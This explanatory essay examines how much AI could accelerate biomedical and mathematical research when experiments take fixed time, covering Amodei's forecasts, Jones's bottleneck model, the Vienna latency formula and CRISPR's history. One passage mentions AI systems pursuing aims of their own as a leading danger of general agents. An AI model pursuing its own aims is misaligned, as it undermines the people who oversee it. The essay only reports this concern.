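# How far intelligence can speed up science when experiments take time

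## The claim that AI could fit a century of science into ten years

Some AI developers expect AI to compress decades of scientific discoveries into a few years. They talk most about biology and medicine, where faster research could bring cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and other illnesses that have resisted treatment. Computers already do some of the thinking in research far faster than people do. Sceptics point out that the rest of the work includes waiting for cell cultures to grow and mice to age, and that measuring five-year survival in patients takes five years. How far AI can speed up science depends on how much of research is waiting rather than thinking, and on whether better thinking can remove some of the waiting.

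### Once round the research loop

The research loop is the cycle from a hypothesis to a test, its result and the next test. A biologist who wants a strain of yeast that grows in saltier broth might start with the hypothesis that the cells die because they cannot pump sodium out fast enough. She designs a test by choosing which pump gene to add, how much salt to use and which unaltered cells to grow for comparison. To run it, she puts new DNA into the cells, waits for colonies to appear, moves them into salty broth and waits again. She reads the result from how cloudy the broth has become, then picks the next test.

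Suppose the handling takes one day and the yeast takes three days to grow. The experiment's latency, the time from start to result, is then four days. Three of those days are fixed waiting time, which a biological or physical process sets and the experimenter cannot shorten. She can test 96 strains together on a plastic plate with 96 small wells, which multiplies her throughput, the number of experiments she finishes in a given period, but the latency is still four days. A batch like this, whose results she reads before choosing the next batch, is called a round.

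Now suppose the best strain needs three changes, and she cannot sensibly choose the second or third until she knows which change worked in the round before. The project then has a serial depth of three, meaning that at least three rounds must follow one another. Three rounds of four days take 12 days, or 21 if she also thinks for three days before each round. An assistant who did all the thinking instantly would cut the project to 12 days, and one who also had perfect, instantaneous robots would cut it to nine. To get below nine, she has to know yeast well enough to guess two of the changes at once, or find a test that gives a result before the cells finish growing.

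### Amodei's essay and its five limits

The best-known case for a very large speed-up is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before he became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His timeline starts when "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment or people. Millions of copies, which he collectively calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would each run at 10 to 100 times human speed. In a footnote, he bases that range on AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds.

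Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such a country could do. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific problem within seconds or days. He answers that someone still has to build the hardware and run the biological experiments. The second is that real-world data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, but acknowledges in a footnote that the writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised it seriously, though he doubts that they fully believe it.

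To find a position in between, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help. He proposes asking the same question about thinking. His term "marginal returns to intelligence" refers to how much faster a task goes with more or better thinking when everything else stays the same. He then lists five factors that could limit those returns, as a shortage of planes limits the use of more pilots.

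1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at their own pace, and many experiments have to come in sequence. A large project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no further intelligence can lower.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
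3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days.
4. Constraints from humans. These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits. An AI that shared human values would not simply override them.
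5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation uses a minimum of energy for every bit it erases.

Most of these limits are stricter in the short run than in the long run. A clever enough researcher might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build an instrument that collects the missing data, or help reform the trial system. Amodei expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve in the first years, and then expects it to find more and more ways around all of them except physical law. In the yeast laboratory, the AI would at first have to wait for the yeast to grow, but later it might design a test that needs no growing yeast.

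### Why ten times

Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI would achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He bases the figure on his judgement about a small class of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as gene editing. He estimates that about one major discovery of this kind arrives each year, and that together they drive more than half of the progress in biology. Judging by how past ones came about, he thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. He thinks the rest of biology mostly follows from these discoveries. He says that this is a guess.

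Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both a hundred times the normal pace. His reason is that experiments and hardware have a latency, and researchers have to repeat them some irreducible number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. If an animal experiment takes six months, researchers can run two in a row in one year and twenty in ten. In each round they can run as many experiments in parallel as money and laboratory space allow, and Amodei adds in a footnote that AI may learn more from each round, so that fewer rounds are needed.

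Amodei's limit is thus more a minimum on elapsed time than a maximum on speed. But a thousand years of ordinary progress presumably contains longer chains of dependent discoveries than a hundred years does. If the chains grow in proportion to the progress, fitting a thousand years into ten leaves no more time for each step than fitting a hundred years into one. His argument therefore depends on his belief that many, perhaps most, of the important discoveries are independent of one another.

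He treats clinical trials, the longest wait in medicine, separately. He argues that much of their slowness comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to tell its effect from chance, whereas a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and qualifies for faster approval. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been defensible. He assumes roughly a year per drug from start to finish, with "a few tries", which fits comfortably within ten years.

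In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei put the typical passage through the American or European regulatory system at seven to eight years. At that pace, a decade allows one attempt but not a second that learns from the first one's failure. For the forecast to hold, the pipeline would have to shrink to about a seventh of its length. He expects larger treatment effects to shorten it somewhat without any reform. For the rest, he wants regulators to prepare to accept simulations in place of some tests, and to accept more surrogate endpoints, which are measures that doctors can read early and use to predict a slower outcome.

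### What he has said since

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei still thought a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade" was likely. He has kept that ratio, though his starting date and his confidence have changed more.

At an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026, Dario Amodei said he did not expect the effect within two years but that it "might" come a decade from now, according to *«كلود للبحث العلمي»* (Claude for Scientific Research) in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* lists his reasons: the abilities of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research. In August he defended the tenfold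 figure on X and said he expected early signs of progress within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

Amodei later made stronger claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", counting from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI, as he had before. In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes the video and a reply by Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, who called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. In their letter to the same investors, the founders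 wrote more cautiously of "potentially curing" such diseases.

The November version claims more than the essay did. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 timeline was conditional on powerful AI and had different goals for each disease. In the essay, Amodei expected cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, thought that some rare cancers might persist, and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The November version also shortens the timeline. In June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if current trends in AI held for another year or two. Adding five to ten years puts the end of the compressed century between 2032 and 2038, so "less than a decade" from late 2026 leaves out the later part of his own range. The 2024 version is the better one to test because it is conditional and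 backed by an argument, while the November version is a sales pitch.

### Too low, or too high

Some readers who expect AI to go far beyond human ability think the forecast is too low. Amodei imagines a country of AI systems that remain somewhat better and much faster than the best human researchers for the whole five to ten years. These readers object that systems that good at research would also be good at AI research, so they would build much smarter successors and run many more of them. In footnote 10, Amodei grants that AI will probably build better AI, but he answers that the successors would run into the same limits other than intelligence, so the effect would be smaller than people imagine.

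His critics doubt that anyone can know that the returns fall away, because that would require confidence that no bottleneck has a way round it, and nobody has put nearly enough thought into looking for one. He argues that a few tools drove most of the progress in biology because they cut through its complexity, and the critics ask why such tools should exist only in biology. Machines that build things molecule by molecule could make experiments much faster, and even robots with human dexterity would help a great deal. Far more energy and far better computers might make it possible to run simulations that are hopeless today. Some also suspect that the figure is partly diplomatic, since he says in another footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb.

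The objection is partly right. Amodei gives good reasons to expect a delay, but he doesn't derive its length, and nothing in the essay shows that the minimum is years rather than months. The proposed remedies are less convincing. Better robots remove handling time and raise throughput, but they shorten the yeast project only from 12 days to nine. Simulation could shorten it further, but someone first has to learn how the cells behave, mostly from real cells. Molecular machines would need years of experiments, or months if the optimists are right, before they could speed up other research.

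An August 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei's timetable is too fast. Its author, who trained in neuroscience, accepts that superhuman AI could greatly improve every researcher's work, including the choice of which experiments to run, but thinks biology often lacks the data AI would need. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and is the usual proof of what AI can do for biology, had a large, clean collection of measured structures to learn from and a well-defined answer to produce. Cancer research has neither. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and much of the data that would explain them does not exist yet. The author argues that AI cannot be trained on what has not been measured, and some of these measurements are hard to make. A biopsy shows a tumour at one moment, and measuring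 what is inside a cell kills the cell, so researchers cannot watch the same cells evolve.

Researchers must then wait for outcomes. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues that a drug that is more likely to work does not take less time to prove. A trial to find out whether patients stay free of cancer for five years takes five years. A proxy measure could shorten it, and AI could help find one, but the data needed to show that the proxy is reliable have to come from trials that run at today's pace.

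Amodei partly answers this by pointing out that a large effect allows a smaller trial. In some diseases, a large effect also shows early. The COVID vaccine trials could finish quickly because volunteers were exposed to the virus within weeks. Treatments for slow diseases take longer to test, and his window of 5 to 10 years has room for only one trial with a five-year outcome, or two at most. He concedes this for ageing in footnote 18, where he notes that people might double the human lifespan within that period without yet knowing it.

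The two sides are partly measuring different things. Amodei's tenfold figure is for the rate of discoveries, above all of new tools, which could rise that much even if proven cures arrive years later. The record so far fits the view that latency matters. *Claude accelerates protein design*, from Anthropic, acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries came in areas such as mathematics, where results are relatively fast to check, and that checking is slower and more expensive in the life sciences. That evidence is weak on its own, since mathematics may also suit current AI better. According to Transformer, no drug that its makers present as discovered by AI had reached the market by August 2026.

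### General agents and narrow tools

AlphaFold is a narrow tool, an AI system built for one kind of task, for people who run the research to use. Amodei's forecast is about a general agent, which he describes as a "virtual biologist". Such an agent can plan and carry out most kinds of research work by itself, including choosing experiments and directing machines or people.

Products now on sale fall between the two. R&D World describes Claude Science, which Anthropic released in a test version in mid-2026, as having a coordinating agent that starts specialist sub-agents for single tasks and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations. A scientist still runs the project. Fortune (2026) reported on partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in which AI agents take on analysis, annotation and coordination, work that can stretch a research project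 into years. Anthropic's Jonah Cool named the compressed-century essay as an inspiration. In the yeast laboratory, these agents would shorten the three days of thinking before each round but not the three days of growing.

General agents and narrow tools are not entirely separate, because a general agent can also build narrow tools. Amodei's first example, in a footnote on what AI-enabled biology might produce, is general systems that speed up the building of specialised ones like AlphaFold. But the two kinds of system carry very different risks. The first danger he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* is AI systems that pursue aims of their own, which a program that only predicts protein shapes does not do. He attributes the dangers in that essay to the same "powerful AI" that is supposed to cure diseases.

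Faster medicine is one of the main reasons developers give for accepting the risks of advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. The essay opens with the cures AI could bring, then calls for slower gains in AI capability. How much harm that slowdown would do depends on how much general agents add to medical research. If they could bring most cures forward by decades, a modest delay could mean many more deaths, since cancer alone kills more than 188,000 people every week, by Transformer's count. If yeast experiments, mouse studies and five-year trials delay a general agent about as much as they delay a human scientist with good narrow tools, waiting would lead to far fewer deaths, and the medical argument for hurrying would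 be much weaker. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She has written that she would wait a little longer for a cure if the time went into approaching the technology more carefully.

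## How much extra intelligence yields when experiments keep their pace

Amodei named the marginal returns to intelligence but gave no way to calculate them. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, provides an economic model for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). A month earlier, in August 2025, a group at the Medical University of Vienna had posted a much simpler formula for biomedical projects. If one twelfth of a project is waiting and AI does everything else infinitely fast, Jones's model can give a speed-up of 144 times, while the Vienna formula gives 12. The results differ because of how each treats waiting time that money can't shorten.

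### Research as a bundle of tasks

Jones treats research as a very large number of tasks, such as reading papers, writing code, preparing samples and analysing measurements. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Machines here include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as it can. Progress can mean anything from a better solar cell to longer survival with a heart condition.

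His production function, the equation that turns work on the tasks into progress, is:

Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ below zero

Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, and Ż is the speed at which it improves. Each task has a label j between 0 and 1, and r(j) is the work that people or machines complete on task j. ∫ adds up the contributions of all the tasks. ζ only sets the scale, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. The speed of progress is an average of the work completed on all the tasks, and θ (theta) determines the type of average.

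The lower the bottleneck parameter θ, the more the slowest tasks hold back the rest. If two equally important tasks both run at speed 1 and a machine speeds one of them up to 100, their ordinary average (θ = 1) rises to 50.5. Their harmonic average (θ = −1) rises only to 1.98, and it stays below 2 however fast the machine becomes. As θ goes towards minus infinity, the average approaches the smaller of the two speeds, which is still 1.

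Jones thinks θ is near −1 in a typical field. His main evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But the estimates come from differences in the people doing the research, and nobody knows whether better machines combine with the rest of the work in the same way. Jones also gives an example from economics, his own subject. Inverting the matrix behind one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy is not advancing millions of times faster than it used to. This is good evidence that arithmetic was not what held economics back, but weaker evidence about a general agent, which would also choose the questions and write the papers.

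### Slightly better machines and infinitely better ones

For small improvements, Jones finds that making all research machines 1% more productive at first speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. Pay accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending in American and OECD statistics, which leaves a third for everything else. A 10% improvement in research machines would speed up research by about 3%. The figure for AI alone is lower, because the remaining third also covers buildings, materials and instruments that no AI can replace.

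The machines' share of the budget also shrinks as they improve. A laboratory with very productive machines can spend less on them and more on the slow human tasks, so the next improvement affects a smaller part of the budget. This is why the marginal returns to intelligence fall in this model. Jones calculates that if every machine in use today became infinitely productive while people kept their current tasks, progress would speed up 2.25 times at θ = −1. If AI could do only half of the machine work, and the microscopes and accelerators stayed as they are, progress would speed up 1.44 times.

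Progress speeds up far more when machines take over more tasks. Suppose people do all the work in a laboratory, and the budget pays for one unit of work on each task. If machines take over half the tasks and do them infinitely well at negligible cost, the laboratory can move its people to the other half, so each remaining task gets two units of work. At θ = −1, the harmonic average of two and infinity is four, so progress runs four times as fast. As θ goes to minus infinity, only the slowest tasks count, and the speedup falls to two times. If machines take over nine tenths of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten units of work, and the speedup is 100 times at θ = −1 and falls to 10 times as θ goes to minus infinity.

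The general rule follows from Jones's equation for the best use of a fixed budget. If machines do a share γ of the tasks infinitely well, research on the same budget goes faster by

[1 / (1 − γ)]^((θ − 1)/θ)

than it would with people alone. The exponent is 2 at θ = −1 and falls towards 1 as θ goes to minus infinity. At θ = −1/2, a value Jones also considers, it is 3, and automating half the tasks gives a gain of eight. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on a parameter that economists have measured only indirectly.

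Jones's examples start from research as it is today, with a third of the spending on machines. He finds that infinitely capable AI would speed up progress at most 4 times if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, and at most 225 times if it took over 90% of them. At θ = −1, the tenfold speed-up that Amodei forecasts requires AI to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers now do. Below that share, according to Jones, no amount of machine intelligence is enough. Above it, the required productivity falls quickly. Machines have to be about 100 times as productive as now if AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, but only about 10 times if it takes over 80%.

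These figures apply when the better machines first arrive, and whether the pace lasts depends on φ. In fields where each further percentage gain gets harder, the speed-up shrinks as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Jones cites evidence that this has happened in computer chips and in the whole economy. He also thinks bottlenecks repeat at a higher level. A person who no longer risks dying of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so living much longer in good health requires progress on nearly all the major diseases. A tenfold speed-up in cancer research alone would add much less than ten times the usual gain in healthy years.

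### What the budget cannot buy

With the technology fixed, doubling the budget in Jones's model doubles the speed of progress. That is reasonable if the remaining tasks are pipetting or interviewing patients, because the laboratory can hire more people to do them. It makes no sense if the remaining task is growing yeast, because the biologist's freed assistants can't make the yeast grow faster.

Suppose machines do half the tasks infinitely well and the other half consists of waiting. Money freed from the automated tasks can no longer increase the work done on the remaining ones, which stay at one unit each. At θ = −1, the gain falls from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2. With nine tenths of the tasks automated and the same θ, it falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. As θ goes to minus infinity, the gain disappears.

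In the 21-day yeast project, thinking and handling take 12 days and growth takes nine. If the shares of tasks match the shares of time, Jones's rule at θ = −1 gives a speed-up of 5.4 times. A single project can't speed up that much, because it would have to finish in under four days and the yeast needs nine to grow. The figure can still be right as a rate of progress across the whole laboratory, since the savings could pay for more incubators and more projects run in parallel.

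The model also ignores the order of tasks. An average is the same whichever task comes first, so the production function cannot represent serial depth. This is a reasonable simplification for Jones's purpose, which was to estimate how much progress a research dollar buys, but a serious omission when estimating how soon a particular cure could arrive.

### A formula that keeps the waiting

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put the waiting back in. They divide a project into time that AI or robots could shorten and time that biology sets:

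Total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + fixed waiting time

Their example is a three-year project, roughly the length of a PhD. They allot 24 months to what they call cognitive work, which includes reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months to physical work in the laboratory. Three of those 12 months are fixed waiting, for example while cells grow or a tumour develops. They then compare research without general-purpose AI with two levels of it. "Next-level" AI, which they consider achievable with current systems, doubles the speed of both kinds of work. "Maximum-level" AI does expert research with little or no supervision, much like a general agent with its own robots, and speeds up cognitive work 100 times and laboratory work 25 times. The project then takes this many months:

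| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

At the maximum level, the 24 months of cognitive work shrink to about a quarter of a month, and the nine months of compressible laboratory work shrink to a little over a third of a month. The three months of waiting do not change. The project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of its original length, and waiting rises from 8% of the total to 83%. A further tenfold increase in both speeds would save only about half a month. Even infinitely fast AI could not finish the project in less than three months, 12 times faster than today.

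The formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is closely related to Jones's model. It gives the speed of a whole system as the harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, and Jones cites it as a case where θ is −1. But the Vienna group holds one part, the waiting, at its present speed, while Jones lets the laboratory put the resources it saves into whatever work is left. With one twelfth of the project left, his rule gives 12 times 12, or 144.

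The tenfold speed-up, which appears to support Amodei's forecast, depends heavily on the assumption that a hypothetical project spends only three of its 12 laboratory months waiting. If six of those months were waiting, the same AI would cut the project to about 6.5 months, a speed-up of 5.6 times. With nine months of waiting, the project would take 9.4 months, a speed-up of less than four times. The group acknowledges that research on whole animals will gain less than work with cells in a dish or on a computer.

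### Where the speed-ups come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues, who published the peer-reviewed version in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, took their speed-ups from a literature review. They searched work from the five years to March 2025 for concrete speed-ups from AI or automation, and found 20 figures in 16 publications. Most fell into two clusters. The lower cluster was below 3 times, and they chose 2 as a typical value. The upper cluster was above 10 times for laboratory work and above 50 times for cognitive work, and they chose 25 and 100 respectively, which they regard as conservative.

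The lower cluster includes studies of jobs outside science, such as consulting, office writing and programming, from 2022 and 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The upper cluster for cognitive work consists of three systems. One wrote Wikipedia-style science articles in eight minutes each, which human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours. Another took five minutes to find which genes were more active in one set of samples than in another, a job for which two university facilities allow 10 to 12 hours. The third went from a literature search to finished computational experiments in about eight hours, which usually takes 7 to 14 weeks. None of these tasks required hands-on lab work, and all were narrow enough to have a clear endpoint.

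Several of the laboratory figures measure throughput. A robotic chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, handling 16 samples at a time. A person would need about half a day per experiment, so the group counts this as a 40-fold speed-up. No single reaction had to run faster to achieve this, and the group warns that such robots gain mainly from working in parallel and around the clock. Dividing nine months of laboratory work by 25 is therefore fair if those months consist of many similar, independent experiments, but too generous if each experiment depends on the last.

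Other figures are projections or claims by companies. Three of the 20 come from one protein-engineering study. The actual project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months for the usual method. The other two figures are the researchers' estimates for a better-planned project and for ideal conditions, which they put at up to 50 times faster. A doctoral student also reported repeating years of earlier work in one week on an automated platform. But someone who repeats a finished project already knows which experiments to run, and finding that out may have taken most of the original years.

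Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs customers' experiments remotely on its own machines, claims to produce publication-quality data 90 times faster than a conventional laboratory, in 24 hours instead of three months. It also claims to roughly halve the time to publication, from 1.96 years to one year. Both claims are marketing, but they illustrate how a very large speedup in one step can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole project when the other steps stay slow.

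### What eight biologists disputed

To test their numbers, Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight researchers to each think of a biomedical study they had led or coordinated and published in a leading journal, and to imagine that everyone involved, including reviewers and ethics committees, had AI at the maximum level. The studies had actually taken six years on average, twice as long as the project in the hypothetical example. About 73% of that time was cognitive work, close to the two thirds in the example.

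Most of the eight respondents thought the speed-ups were too high for the scientific work itself. All seven who answered the question on experimental design called a 100-fold speed-up an overestimate, and seven of eight said the same about generating hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running experiments. Respondents were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found a 100-fold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing manuscripts, and three of eight for publication. Eight people are too few to support firm conclusions, and one wrote that they expected most of their own estimates to be wrong.

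Their doubts affect the total less than longer waiting would. If cognitive work speeds up only 10 times and laboratory work only five, the 36-month project takes 7.2 months, still five times faster than today. If the waiting triples from three months to nine, the project takes longer than that even with the original speed-ups. The eight researchers disagreed widely about how much waiting limits progress. Three called biological and physical time limits crucial, one called them major, two moderate, one minor and one insignificant. Differences in their research may explain some of the disagreement. One needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after treatment, so a single round would take all the waiting time assumed in the example.

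The formula also treats ethics approval and publication as cognitive work, although most of the time they take is spent waiting in queues. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study the group cites, while reviewers spend about six hours on each review. In the eight researchers' projects, approval and publication together took almost 16 months on average. If those queues stayed as they are and everything else ran at the maximum speeds, the average project would still take about 17 months instead of 72, even without any biological waiting. Institutions could shorten the queues. Matthias Samwald, who led the study, says in MedUni Vienna's *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* that scientists will have to rethink how they collaborate, publish and review. They can also avoid some of the delay by building on results before a journal publishes them.

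An error in the other direction may be larger. The group deliberately assumed that researchers would run the same experiments as now, without replacing some with simulations or choosing them well enough to need fewer. In the formula, greater intelligence shortens the planning of an experiment but never makes the experiment unnecessary. One of the eight described a project that had spent 12 months optimising the wrong thing. An AI that noticed the mistake in the first week would have saved nearly all of that year, including any time spent waiting for cells. The same researcher doubted that an AI with human-level intellect would notice, and pointed out that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money on the wrong idea even faster. The forecast of 3.6 months therefore applies to AI that runs the same experiments as people, and an AI that chose experiments better could beat it.

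### Research with nothing to wait for

Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics enormously and drug development only modestly. In mathematics, AI can already carry out the whole research loop on a computer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) collects developments in mathematics from 2026. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that depends on large physical facilities, and he wanted to know what purpose such laboratories would serve once reasoning became plentiful.

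In May, the AI company OpenAI released a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Ten further results followed, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September, the company claimed a proof about the equations that describe fluid flow, produced with as many as 10,000 AI agents. In October, it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but the others may contain errors.

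DeBardeleben's other example, the degree–diameter problem, does not depend on a company's account of its own work. Mathematicians look for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and every point can be reached from any other within a given number of steps. With three links per point and two steps, the largest network has ten points. For most larger combinations of links and steps, nobody knows the largest possible network, and a public table records the best found so far for 126 of them. By 7 October 2026, its log listed 192 new records for the year, spread over 80 of the 126 combinations, so some records were broken more than once within months. A computer can check each claim exactly by counting links and steps.

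He cautions that the log is incomplete for earlier years, so part of the jump may come from better record-keeping. The burst of records coincided with the spread of AI-assisted search, but that does not establish that AI caused it. The count also doesn't measure how important the new networks are. It does show how quickly a field can move when a search program can test its own guesses immediately. In the Vienna formula, such a search has a fixed waiting time of zero, and only the speed of the computers limits the total.

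People slow mathematics down as well. Now that AI can produce candidate results by the hundred, DeBardeleben expects progress to be limited by how fast other mathematicians can review, correct and absorb them. Similarly, the scientific community's ability to absorb the new tools was the only one of 12 possible limits that all eight biologists rated at least moderate. Lean removes part of the problem because it checks the steps of a formal proof automatically, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question and decide whether the answer is interesting.

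DeBardeleben considers an objection to his own argument, that capable agents should also make it easier to choose questions and check claims, since both are forms of reasoning. He accepts that agents can improve the analysis, but answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. He imagines agents searching for a material that can survive an extreme environment. They propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme picks six to make, and the instrument schedule has room for only two. The search for record networks has no such queue, because the same computer can propose a network and measure it.

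## Answers that need no new experiment

Some questions about the physical world need no new experiment because someone has already made the measurements that answer them. The answer may be in a public database, or split between papers in two different journals. A researcher who finds it avoids a round of experiments and the wait for results. The biologist with the yeast, for example, might learn which sodium pump to add from a twenty-year-old paper on seaweed. The more such answers exist, the more a general agent could discover before its first cell culture had finished growing.

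### Three signs that ideas were scarce

Amodei thinks biology's most important tools came late mainly because too few people had the right ideas, and his forecast of a tenfold speed-up depends on that view. He points to three signs. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill rather than luck or long experiments. Many of them could have been made years earlier. The successful projects were also often small and improvised, or began as afterthoughts, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the delay.

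None of this is conclusive. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets better students, equipment and grants, which help with the next. It is much easier to see which odd observation deserved attention in hindsight than when it is one of thousands. A small budget shows only that the experiments were cheap, and the researchers may still have needed them. Amodei's main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, and enough of its history is on record to check whether it supports his claim.

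### What CRISPR was waiting for

The DNA of many bacteria contains stretches in which one short sequence repeats many times, with a different "spacer" between repeats. Many spacers are copies of DNA from viruses that once infected the cell's ancestors. The cell copies a spacer into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and this RNA guides a cutting protein to any virus with a matching sequence. To edit genes, researchers replace this RNA with their own guide, so that the protein, usually Cas9, cuts the DNA they choose.

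Most of the dates below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *A Tool for Genome Editing* (2020), the background paper for that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Eric Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016). Lander ran the Broad Institute, which was in a dispute over CRISPR patents at the time, and MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist's Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) warned that readers might find his account biased. People outside that dispute did most of the early work he describes.

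| Year | Step | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese group reports strange repeats in the gut bacterium *E. coli* | Data: few people had read any bacterial DNA |
| 1993–1995 | Francisco Mojica, in Spain, finds similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe, connects them with the 1987 report and argues that they must do something important | An idea, once both sequences existed |
| 2003, published 2005 | Mojica matches spacers to viruses and proposes that they belong to an immune system | Data: the same search had failed when databases were smaller |
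| 2007 | Researchers at Danisco, a maker of dairy cultures, and their colleagues show that bacteria become immune by adding spacers | A new experiment; the idea was already in print |
| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that the system attacks DNA | A new experiment; one published guess had been RNA |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier's group finds a second RNA that the system needs | New data, which surprised the group |
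| 2012 | Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna make Cas9 cut DNA of their choice | New experiments, then an idea: fusing the two RNAs into one |

Mojica's search comes closest to a discovery made by thought alone. In August 2003 he copied out spacers with a word processor and pasted them one by one into BLAST, a program that looks for similar sequences in public databases. By the end of the week he had checked 4,500. Only 88 resembled anything known, but two thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA linked to the microbe that carried the spacer. One spacer, from a strain of *E. coli*, matched a virus called P1, and biologists already knew that this strain resisted P1.

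An AI could have done that week's work in minutes and repeated it every time the database grew, but it could not have found a match before someone had sequenced the virus. Lander reports that Mojica had tried the same search earlier without success. Two French groups independently reached similar conclusions, and all three groups published in 2005, which suggests that enough data had only just become available. One French group had 61 plague samples from a 1960s outbreak in Vietnam, but nobody could compare their spacers until someone had sequenced the DNA.

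Mojica then spent about 18 months trying to get the paper published. Four journals rejected it, two of them without sending it to reviewers. He already had the idea and the data, but the editors didn't see why the result mattered.

The wrong guesses are better evidence of the limits of reasoning. Before 2003, biologists had proposed that the CRISPR repeats helped regulate genes or repair DNA. In 2005 Alexander Bolotin, who led one of the French groups, suggested that the system worked by blocking the virus's RNA. Charpentier's group expected Cas9 to cut once it had its guide RNA, but when she and Doudna mixed the two in a test tube, Cas9 cut nothing until they added a second RNA. A rival team published similar cutting experiments but missed the importance of that second RNA.

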